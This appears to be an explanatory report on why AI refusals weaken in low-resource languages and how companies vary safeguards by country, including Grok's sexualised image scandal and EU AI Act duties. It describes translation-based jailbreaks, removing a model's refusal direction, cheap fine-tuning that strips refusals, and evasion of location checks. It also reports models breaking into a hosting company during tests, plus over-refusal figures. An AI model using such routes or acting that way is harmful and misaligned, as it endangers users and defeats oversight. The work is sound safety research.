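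Claude Fable 5.1 gave eleven times as many harmful answers on the API without a system prompt as in Anthropic's app, a much wider gap than Grok's between English and Bengali. A Bengali speaker using a well-protected app might therefore be safer than an English speaker using the API without a system prompt, even if the model refuses less reliably in Bengali. But the app's instructions may also work less well in some languages than in others.

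## Why refusals weaken across languages and how they can be repaired

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. Failure rates don't show which happened. In the first case the model probably needs more training in the language, while in the second a small adjustment might be enough. Researchers can investigate the cause in open-weight models, whose internal calculations they can read and change.

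### How a model comes to refuse

A language model processes a request in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the text so far. To find out how a model represents harm, researchers record the activations for many harmful and harmless requests, average each group, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction that points from harmless to harmful. A request's harmfulness score is how far its activations lie along that direction:

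s(x) = h(x) · v,

where h(x) is the list of activations for request x and v is the direction, scaled to length 1.

Refusal then takes roughly two steps. A harmful request produces a high score, and that score leads the model to refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested this by removing the direction from three models' activations as they answered harmful requests in widely used languages. One model then refused almost none of the requests, and the other two refused less than 15%.

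Suppose a model refuses requests whose harmfulness score passes 5, and that in English harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones average 2. If the averages in Swahili are 4 and −2, the model separates harmful from harmless requests just as well as in English, but it answers most of the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold for Swahili would fix this. But if both kinds of request average 2 in Swahili, the score can't distinguish them, and a lower threshold would only add over-refusal.

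### Harmful requests that score too low

In a June 2026 paper, Aziz and colleagues argue that low-resource languages are mostly like the first case. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took an existing set of English requests with machine translations into 13 languages, added translations into nine more, and grouped the 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones, which were Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba.

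Over-refusal was also worse in the low-resource languages, at 9.9% versus about 1% in the high-resource ones. Much of this came from Yoruba, where Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless requests.

The researchers then scored every request along a direction calculated only from the high-resource languages. In most languages, including some where the model rarely refused, a randomly chosen harmful request scored above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average. Adding more of the direction to the activations made the model refuse many of these requests, though the researchers had to add more of it than in high-resource languages.

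The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the direction may partly reflect subject matter, such as weapons, rather than harm itself.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) avoided much of this problem by pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one. The study used Sarvam-30B, an open-weight model built for English and Indian languages. In the model's middle layers, the harm directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The English signal was stronger, which fits the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found elsewhere.

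Kompella and Mahajan also looked at what happens after the model detects harm. Sarvam-30B sends each piece of text through a few of 128 specialised components, called experts. In a middle layer, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. In the last layer, at most two were. The overlap fell in much the same way in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Sarvam-30B thus seems to detect harm in much the same way across these languages but to write refusals with different experts, which may be less well trained in some languages. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation for the weaker refusals.

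### How much of the English signal reaches four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, August 2026) found much less in common between languages. The study tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then wrote a second version of each, adapted to local culture.

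For each language, the researchers calculated the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. They then measured how much of the English difference it retained:

retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%.

A share of 100% means harmful requests differ from harmless ones along the English direction as much as they do in English. A share of zero means they don't differ along that direction, and a negative share means harmful requests score lower than harmless ones. For Swahili in Llama, the share is 4.73 / 17.32, or 27.3%.

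That was the highest of the 12 results reported for Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The other 11 were below 10%, and six were negative. Adapting the requests to local culture made little difference, so most of the loss had already occurred with plain translations.

Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to begin a response with a standard refusal phrase, and the average was only about 1%. This probably understates refusal, because the estimate doesn't count refusals in unusual wording or an unexpected language, and the models often switched languages or produced garbled text.

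### Whether the models understand the languages

Both papers conclude that a model can understand a harmful request without refusing it. In one of Oppong and colleagues' examples, Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, which is hard to explain if the model didn't understand the language.

But the two sets of measurements appear to conflict. A negative retained share means that the English direction ranks harmful requests below harmless ones on average. Oppong and colleagues found this for Amharic in both Llama and Qwen2.5, while Aziz and colleagues found that harmful Amharic requests generally scored higher than harmless ones in models from the same families. Differences in the requests and methods could explain this. Aziz and colleagues derived their direction from ten languages combined and used the layer where removing it had the most effect, while Oppong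 and colleagues used English alone and took their main results from layer 16.

I would be wrong to treat the two as equally strong on what causes refusal.

Aziz and colleagues changed the activations and saw refusals change, whereas Oppong and colleagues measured only correlations. But Oppong and colleagues' test requests are more trustworthy because native speakers checked them.

A rival explanation is that models are less proficient in these languages and so distinguish poorly between harmful and harmless requests. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found some support for this in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Bashkir and Tajik rank below Yoruba in a common classification of languages by available data. Qwen2.5 14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. On a measure of how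 cleanly harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters, English scored 0.36, Belarusian 0.17, Tajik 0.07 and Bashkir 0.05.

Ivanova then added the English refusal signal to the model's activations. Compliance fell from about 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The Bashkir signal lined up with the English one in later layers than the one she tested, so measuring at a single layer can miss a signal that is present in others. This might also explain some of Oppong and colleagues' low figures.

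Poor understanding of the language and weak triggering of refusals probably both contribute, by amounts that vary with the language and model. Weak triggering seems to be the larger problem for Gemma in Swahili, while poor understanding may matter more for Qwen in Bashkir. Neither explains why some models, such as Grok, refuse less reliably in English than in other languages.

### What the public safety data contains

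Models probably learn weaker refusals in languages with little safety data. Companies rarely publish their training data, but *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 21 public resources for Hausa, Swahili and French in August 2026. Twenty of these counted as separate datasets. Some cover more than one of the three languages, so the audit split them into 25 "slices" of one language in one dataset: seven for Hausa, ten for Swahili and eight for French.

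Claims of broad coverage often shrank when the auditors looked at a single language:

- One jailbreak test describes 986 Hausa prompts, but its public release contains 300. Another Hausa dataset advertises 17,150 labelled tweets that its creators never released.
- A Swahili collection of 101,014 items merges three earlier collections, and other datasets in the audit reuse some of the same tweets.
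- A dataset covering ten African languages set a minimum translation score of 70. Its Swahili policy documents scored 93.3, but its Hausa ones scored 66.4 and its creators released them anyway.
- Only six of the 25 slices report how often human annotators agreed on the labels for that language.

The auditors also checked whether each language had material originally written in it for six categories of harm. French and Swahili each had such material for four categories, and Hausa had it for two. Neither Swahili nor Hausa had any for self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa had no translated self-harm data either. People often discuss these subjects indirectly, so examples translated from English could easily miss how a Hausa speaker would raise them.

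One person graded each slice, and the search wasn't exhaustive. Companies may also have better private data. But an outside developer who wants to train or test a model in Hausa has much less to work with than the dataset descriptions suggest.

### Training on more languages

The most direct repair is to train the model on harmful and harmless requests in more languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes a way to produce these requests cheaply. AI models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so the researchers first replaced the harmful words with a labelled placeholder, such as "illicit substance". A model then translated the rest and filled the placeholder with something harmful, harmless or, in some versions, specific to the local culture. This turned 2,500 English prompts into more than a million in 44 languages.

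The researchers then trained four small open-weight models, first on good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows results before and after both stages. The failure and over-refusal rates come from a separate test in up to 60 languages. The last column shows the score on a standard set of maths problems.

| Model | Failure rate | Over-refusal | Maths score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
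| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Languages left out of the training improved almost as much as those included. But the training lowered maths scores by 7 to 16 points, and it also made Olmo much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general training data they mixed in caused some of the maths loss. The over-refusal figures are probably too high, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

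A company with a closed model could use this method, because it has the weights and already trains its models to refuse. But it would have to check new languages carefully. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which training a model on a new language weakened its safeguards even though the data was harmless.

### Tying other languages to English

A second approach teaches a model to behave in other languages as it does in English or another high-resource language. It needs matching requests in several languages but fewer new examples of good answers. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which the model learns from its own safer behaviour. The training data covered only four of the ten test languages, yet safety also improved in low-resource languages such as Swahili and Javanese.

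Training a model on another model's refusals is riskier. In one study that Lemofouet and colleagues review, researchers trained open-weight models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, and jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 points. Ambiguous refusals seem to have contributed to the increase, and filtering them out reduced it.

This approach could also work in a closed model if its provider applied it. But it can't teach a model to recognise local harms that it misses in English, and English would be the wrong standard to copy for a model that fails most often in English.

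### Adjusting the internal signals

Aziz and colleagues repaired their models without any retraining. They built a small classifier that reads the model's activations and decides whether a request is harmful. If it is, the system adds the harmfulness direction, and if not, it removes it. For each low-resource language, the researchers calibrated the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. The table gives average refusal rates over the six languages:

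| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% |
| Average | 43.9% → 67.2% | 9.9% → 12.7% |

The adjustment closed about half of the gap with high-resource languages but increased over-refusal by 2.8 points. It also slowed the models by roughly 1 to 2%. Without the examples in each language, Llama became worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

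Gemma's remaining failures occurred mostly because the classifier missed the harmful request. When Qwen failed, the classifier had usually detected the request, but the model still answered after the system added the direction. Better calibration would therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen.

Aziz and colleagues also report that the adjustment didn't reduce scores on a general knowledge test. This is weak reassurance, because most scores were between 23% and 30% before the adjustment, and guessing among the test's four options would give 25%.

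In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan halved the output of a late component that was suppressing refusals. The model then refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with a small loss of fluency. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) instead proposes a small permanent change to the weights, and reports the largest gains in low-resource languages and small models.

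All of these methods require access to the model's internals. The provider of a closed model has that access, but its customers don't. Hosts of open-weight models could also use these methods.

### Filtering outside the model

A filter is the only one of these repairs that a deployer can add to a closed model without the provider's help. It needs labelled examples or a good translation system, and existing products work unevenly across languages. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, one study found that translating text into English before classifying it worked better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. Another team trained a filter on just 1,000 examples and outperformed larger ones. However, a filter can't make the model write a helpful answer to replace the harmful one it blocks.

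### What it would cost to close the gap

Repairing refusals needn't take many examples. At 64 per language, calibrating a model in 100 languages would take 6,400 examples, and the training study began with only 2,500 English prompts. Improvements also spread to languages the researchers hadn't trained on, so a provider may not need a full dataset for every language.

Side effects could be a bigger obstacle, since few companies would accept a 16-point drop in maths to make a model safer in Swahili. A provider might avoid much of that loss by adding multilingual safety data to its normal training, where it can balance safety against other abilities, but none of these studies tested this on a large commercial model.

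Paying native speakers is another expense. Neuwinger and colleagues' human reviewers covered only 11 languages, usually with one or two people each, and disagreed with about a third of the "harmless" labels. Without this kind of review, a provider could unknowingly train its model to refuse ordinary requests. Providers would also need people to write the local examples that translation can't supply, starting with examples about self-harm in languages such as Hausa.

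Repairs are likely to take the most effort for languages that make up little of a model's original training data. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that safety methods bring only marginal gains in such languages. A provider might first have to improve the model's general ability in Bashkir, for example, which would take far more text than a safety repair, and that text may be hard to find.

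## Safeguards and policies that companies set country by country

Differences in safeguards between countries are more often deliberate than differences between languages. No company set out to make its model refuse less reliably in Bashkir than in English, but a company may block a feature in one country and leave it on in another, ask for different proof of age, or show a different helpline number.

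### How a service works out where a user is

A service can't observe directly which country someone is in, so geoblocking depends on an inference from several signals:

| Signal | What it indicates | Why it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network address | Roughly where the user's connection joins the internet | Location databases go out of date, and a roaming phone or an employer's network may connect through another country |
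| Account details | The country or phone number the user gave when signing up | The user may have moved since, or given false details |
| Payment | The country of the bank that issued the card | People keep cards from home when they move, and free users may have no card on file |
| App store | The country of the user's store account | Many people keep an old store account after moving |

A company that uses just one of these signals for every purpose will sometimes choose the wrong country. Suppose a student from Munich spends a week in Chicago. Her network address points to the United States, while her bank card and app store account point to Germany. If she needs a crisis helpline, the service should go by the network address, because she needs a number that works in Chicago. For deciding which country's age rules apply to her account, her home country may matter more.

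Once the service has determined the country, it applies that country's settings. It might refuse the connection, hide a button, run an extra filter on image requests, raise an age limit or change the text of a message.

If a service misidentifies a user's country, the user may lose a lawful feature or miss a protection. People can also evade location checks.

Country settings work best in a provider's own app. Through the API, the provider normally sees the IP address of the deployer's server, not the user's, so only the deployer can apply settings for the user's country.

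### Grok and the images of January 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own website and app. It is also part of Musk's social network X, where users can address the Grok account in public posts. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how X users could get Grok to alter photos of real people with a short instruction in late 2025 and early 2026. Many used it to undress the people in the photos or put them in sexualised poses, and some of those people were children.

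The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 images produced by Grok. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that more than half showed people in minimal clothing. Most of these people were women, and 2% appeared to be minors, which implies at least 200 or so in the sample. Vergnolle gives a much larger figure, at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, and links it to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AI Forensics described a sample and the larger figure is meant as a total for X.

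X at first held users responsible, warning at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X then restricted image editing to paying subscribers, but TechSpot reported that the restriction applied only to public replies to the Grok account. Free users could still edit images elsewhere on X and in the standalone Grok app.

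Governments reacted within days. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California announced one into xAI two days later. The Philippines was preparing its own block, France and India had issued warnings, and Brazil had called for an investigation, according to the Associated Press article *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Canada and the European Union also called for action against X.

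On 14 January, X announced three measures:

| Measure | Whom it affects | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok won't edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis | All users of the Grok account on X | No geographic limit |
| Grok won't generate images of real people in such clothing | All users of the Grok account and of Grok in X | Only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" |
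| Only paying subscribers can create or edit images | Free users | No geographic limit |

Kurtenbach's report described the editing block as local, but X's statement limits only the generation block by location. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* also interprets the statement as a worldwide block on altered images and a local block on generated ones.

This matters because editing starts from a photo, while generation can start from a written description. A model may be able to depict a film star from a description, but it is unlikely to be able to depict a user's classmate unless the user supplies a picture. The worldwide measure therefore covers what is probably the main danger to private individuals. Where generation remains available, famous people are probably the most exposed.

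X also had to decide where such images are illegal, and it geoblocked them in the UK, among other places, according to TechSpot. The wording covers the Grok account and "Grok in X" but not the standalone website and app, so a British user could in principle face different rules on X and in the Grok app.

X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. It said the subscription rule was meant to ensure accountability, presumably because paying customers are easier to identify. Musk asked on X, "Can anyone actually break Grok image moderation?"

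### What journalists found, and what has changed since

Journalists quickly found that the subscription rule wasn't working. On the morning of 15 January, the Associated Press could still use the editing tool without paying, both on X and on the standalone website and app. The Washington Times (2026) found the same on X that afternoon.

The tests provide less evidence about the other two measures. An editing tool can be available and still block requests to undress someone. The Associated Press also got images of people in bikinis from a free account in California, but it didn't report whether the people were real, and X had promised to block generation of such images only where it was illegal. Neither news organisation reported sending the same request from a geoblocked country and an open one, which would show whether the geoblock worked.

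Rachel Morrogh, who runs the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre, called X's restrictions on Grok a smokescreen in Law Society Gazette's *X's Grok restrictions 'a smokescreen'* (2026). She pointed out that people in countries without a block could presumably still alter images of people in countries with one. A geoblock depends on where the user is, so an Irish law that triggers the block for users in Ireland does not stop someone abroad from making an image of a woman in Dublin.

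The worldwide editing block would answer much of this objection if it worked reliably, but it would not protect a well-known Irish woman whom Grok could depict without a photo. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. The finding is consistent with this gap for famous people, but it doesn't prove that Grok was still producing such images, because old content can stay on a platform.

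Ofcom called X's changes a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, and the UK's data protection regulator opened its own, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, as Digital Policy Alert records. Ofcom has also said that current law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom's authority therefore has roughly the same limits as X's promise, covering Grok on X but not necessarily the separate app.

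Ofcom announced its own tests of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some accounts without an age check could reach pornography on X under specific conditions, and X had fixed this. Ofcom has not yet decided whether X broke the law.

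The rules are also changing. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. A European Union ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December, while the European Commission's investigation of X was still open. A company that bases a geoblock on local law has to update its list of countries as laws change, or the list will be wrong even if the company locates every user correctly.

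Vergnolle argues that X should have anticipated the problem. X has published three annual reports on the risks of its service, and none mentions Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

### Age checks and settings for teenagers

OpenAI has introduced ChatGPT's protections for teenagers in stages, at different times in different places. It launched parental controls in September 2025, according to *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content*. That month it also said it was building a system to predict users' ages and might ask for identity documents "in some cases or countries", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* reports.

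OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a separate model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The estimate is based on the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active and how their use changes over time. If the model predicts that the user is a minor, ChatGPT adds protections against content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, depictions of self-harm and advice on extreme dieting. ChatGPT also defaults to this safer version when OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age.

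OpenAI said in January that age prediction would reach the EU later, "in the coming weeks to account for regional requirements". In May, *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (OpenAI, 2026) still said it would come "soon". OpenAI didn't specify the requirements, but they may well include European privacy law, since the system analyses people's behaviour.

Teenagers who had given their real age already received extra protections, so the delay mainly affected those who hadn't. A fifteen-year-old who had claimed to be twenty might be moved to the safer version in Chicago but would probably keep the adult version in Lyon.

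OpenAI's announcements don't include error rates, but a hypothetical example can illustrate the effect of a delay. Suppose 1,000 users say they are adults, but 100 of them are minors. If the system detects 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it moves 80 minors and 45 adults to the safer version. During a delay, those 80 minors go unprotected, but the 45 adults don't have to prove their age.

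YouTube, which Google owns, introduced a similar system earlier. It wrongly flagged large numbers of adults as minors, according to Android Authority, and they could regain full access only by proving their age.

The proof of age required also varies by country. OpenAI checks age through an outside company, Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona may ask for both in Italy, and that the documents it accepts differ between countries. An adult in Italy without an accepted document could therefore have more trouble leaving the teen version than an adult in a country where a selfie is enough.

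That help page, which OpenAI updated in November, gives no start date for age prediction in the EU. But it says that people who verify their age in Italy become exempt from age prediction, which suggests the system now operates in at least one EU country.

In August, OpenAI combined many of its protections in a version called ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says users get this version automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. Parents with linked accounts can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, which now include signs of an eating disorder. The model is also supposed to avoid romantic language and not imply that it has feelings.

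The announcement mentions no country limits, but wherever age prediction isn't running, the teen version can reach only teenagers who admit their age. Later that month, the EU placed ChatGPT under its strictest rules for online platforms (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). This may increase the pressure to close any gap in the EU.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to estimate ages well. When age prediction launched, the company planned to add an adult mode to ChatGPT only if the system worked. OpenAI says it aims to protect teenagers while letting adults use ChatGPT as they wish.

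### Crisis helplines and emergency contacts

Crisis help has to differ by country to be useful. The number 988 reaches a crisis line in the United States but would not help someone in Kenya. The worry is that users in some countries get a local number while users in others get only general advice.

OpenAI began adding local resources in the United States and Europe and planned to expand to other markets, according to its *Helping people when they need it most*. It has since partnered with the organisation ThroughLine to add local helplines that users can contact with one click, according to its *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*.

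OpenAI's page about the helplines isn't yet available in German, so German readers see the English version with a note in German explaining this. ChatGPT itself may well present the helplines in German, but someone in distress who looks for help on that page may have to read it in a second language.

In May 2026, OpenAI started offering a more personal kind of help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how it works:

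1. An adult user names another adult, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. If automated systems detect that the user may be seriously considering self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained staff review the situation, aiming to do so in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the risk is serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message asking them to check in. The message doesn't include the conversation.

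ChatGPT's trusted contacts feature is available in "most countries and territories", according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, which doesn't name the exceptions. Contacts must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. OpenAI also doesn't enable the feature in shared workspaces for businesses and universities, so a student who talks to ChatGPT about suicide through a university account lacks a protection they could set up on a personal account.

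The feature also depends on automated systems that, like other filters, may work less well in some languages. If they miss suicidal language in Hausa, for example, no reviewer sees the conversation and no message goes out.

### Whether law, readiness or choice explains a difference

A protection may differ between countries because local law demands more in one of them, because the company hasn't finished preparing it for the other, or because the company has chosen to do only what each country's law requires. Users can't easily tell these apart, and companies don't always explain:

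| Difference | Likely main reason | Company's stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted contacts must be 19 in South Korea | Local law, since adulthood begins at 19 there | None given |
| Age checks in Italy may require both a selfie and a document | Probably local law | None given |
| Age prediction reached the EU late | Not ready, perhaps because of local law | "Regional requirements" |
| Local crisis resources came first to the United States and Europe | Not ready elsewhere | Planned to expand to other markets |
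| Grok's block on generated images applies only in some countries | X chose to do what the law requires | Such images are illegal there |

The EU delay suggests that legal demands can sometimes reduce protection, at least for a while. If privacy rules delayed age prediction, they protected teenagers' data but left some of them in the adult version. When OpenAI proposed in May that European lawmakers require safer settings whenever a provider is unsure of a user's age, it hadn't yet brought its own age prediction to the EU.

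OpenAI also releases features unrelated to safety late in Europe, so this delay doesn't show that it neglects safety there in particular. Computer History, a desktop feature, reached the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK only in August, after it had launched elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Still, "in the coming weeks" turned into more than three months, and users can't tell whether a delay reflects long preparation or low priority unless the company gives a date and a specific reason.

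X chose to limit Grok's geoblock to certain countries. It said it had already built the block and switched it on there, so extending it to other countries would mainly have required a change of settings. Whether X owed people elsewhere the same protection is a separate question.

X's ban on editing photos of real people to show them in bikinis applies to every user in every country and has no exception for consent. X could object that a worldwide block on pictures of real people in bikinis would stop many harmless ones, such as a swimwear company's picture of a model who has agreed to it, but its editing ban already applies worldwide despite the same drawback.

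## What the law requires and where its reach stops

X blocked some of Grok's images only in places where they were illegal, so its users' protection depended partly on local law. Some AI laws apply to the model itself, while others apply to a service and its users in one territory, to a company's claims, or to its handling of personal data. None of the laws discussed here requires a company to protect all users of a model equally.

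### The EU's duties for model providers

The EU AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in the stricter group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *Article 55* of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

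Most of these providers rely on a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, according to a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show compliance another way.

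Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of human control, large cyberattacks, manipulation of many people or of powerful decision-makers, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also consider other risks, such as those to public mental health. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. Poor advice to suicidal users in one language could do terrible harm without meeting that definition.

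When versions of a model have different safeguards, the Code requires signatories to describe each version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to explain how the safeguards differ. Anthropic, which signed the Code, should therefore have to describe both Fable and Mythos. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to deal with systemic risk, so the AI Office may know of gaps that users don't.

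### Whether those duties reach hosts

A company that hosts a model usually isn't its provider. In the Commission's view, the provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, for example through an API or a cloud service. Uploading a model to another company's repository doesn't make that company the provider, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Amazon does much more than store files, but the same reasoning suggests it doesn't become Claude's provider by offering Claude on Bedrock.

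The systemic-risk duties therefore don't directly oblige Amazon to make its guardrails work with GPT 5.5. They may still matter indirectly, because Samwald and colleagues require safeguards that suit the way a company releases and distributes its model. If OpenAI relied on filters to keep the risk from biological weapons acceptable, it would have to show that the risk was acceptable for copies on Bedrock too.

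A company that retrains someone else's model becomes its provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original computing effort. This threshold is a poor guide to safety, because retraining on 10 million tokens (pieces of text) can be enough to remove much of a model's refusal training. Computing effort grows roughly in proportion to the text processed, so if the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, that retraining takes less than a millionth of the original effort.

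Companies that build products on these models have separate duties, because the Act also regulates "AI systems". According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), new transparency requirements began to apply to some of these companies in August 2026. One requirement is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The much heavier rules for high-risk systems, such as those that triage emergency patients, won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed them.

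### Whether they require testing in every EU language

Neither Article 55 nor the Code's safety chapter lists any languages in which companies must test. Anthropic tests responses to harmful requests in seven languages, only two of which, English and French, are among the EU's 24 official languages.

There is a good argument that the Code requires testing in languages other than English. Safeguards have to withstand jailbreaks, and testers have to match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. Anyone can machine-translate a request for help with a weapon into Zulu, so testing only in English would miss an easy attack. On this reading, companies should test the languages in which the model is weakest, including those that few people in the EU speak. The argument doesn't extend to a Lithuanian speaker getting worse crisis advice than an English speaker, since that probably isn't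 a systemic risk.

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act also requires providers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' "capabilities and limitations" well. A provider that knows its model is poor at refusing harmful requests in Bulgarian arguably has to tell these companies, but the article doesn't clearly require it to check for such weaknesses. Providers of open-weight models released under a free licence are exempt from this duty unless the models pose systemic risk.

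### Whether they protect people outside the EU

Article 55 concerns risks "at Union level", so a provider doesn't have to show that its safeguards work for people in Kenya. Kenyans may still benefit if the provider improves the weights that everyone uses.

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers foreign providers and deployers if people use the output of their AI system in the EU, and it also lists affected people located there. This scope could matter for the new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 as part of the AI Omnibus, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

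One objection to geoblocking Grok was that someone abroad could still make an image of a woman in Dublin. If that person posted the image where people in Ireland could see it, a regulator could argue that the output was used in the EU. The ban is only days old, so it's too early to know whether courts would accept that argument. Even if they did, the ban wouldn't help a woman in Nairobi whose picture circulates only in Kenya.

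### How the Commission enforces the rules

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers apply wherever the company is headquartered, and refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

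The European Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if the discussions aren't enough. It may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

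The first formal cases may be against Anthropic and OpenAI. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open investigations that month or in January. During tests, OpenAI's models had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. The Commission says it has so far only requested information and is assessing the replies.

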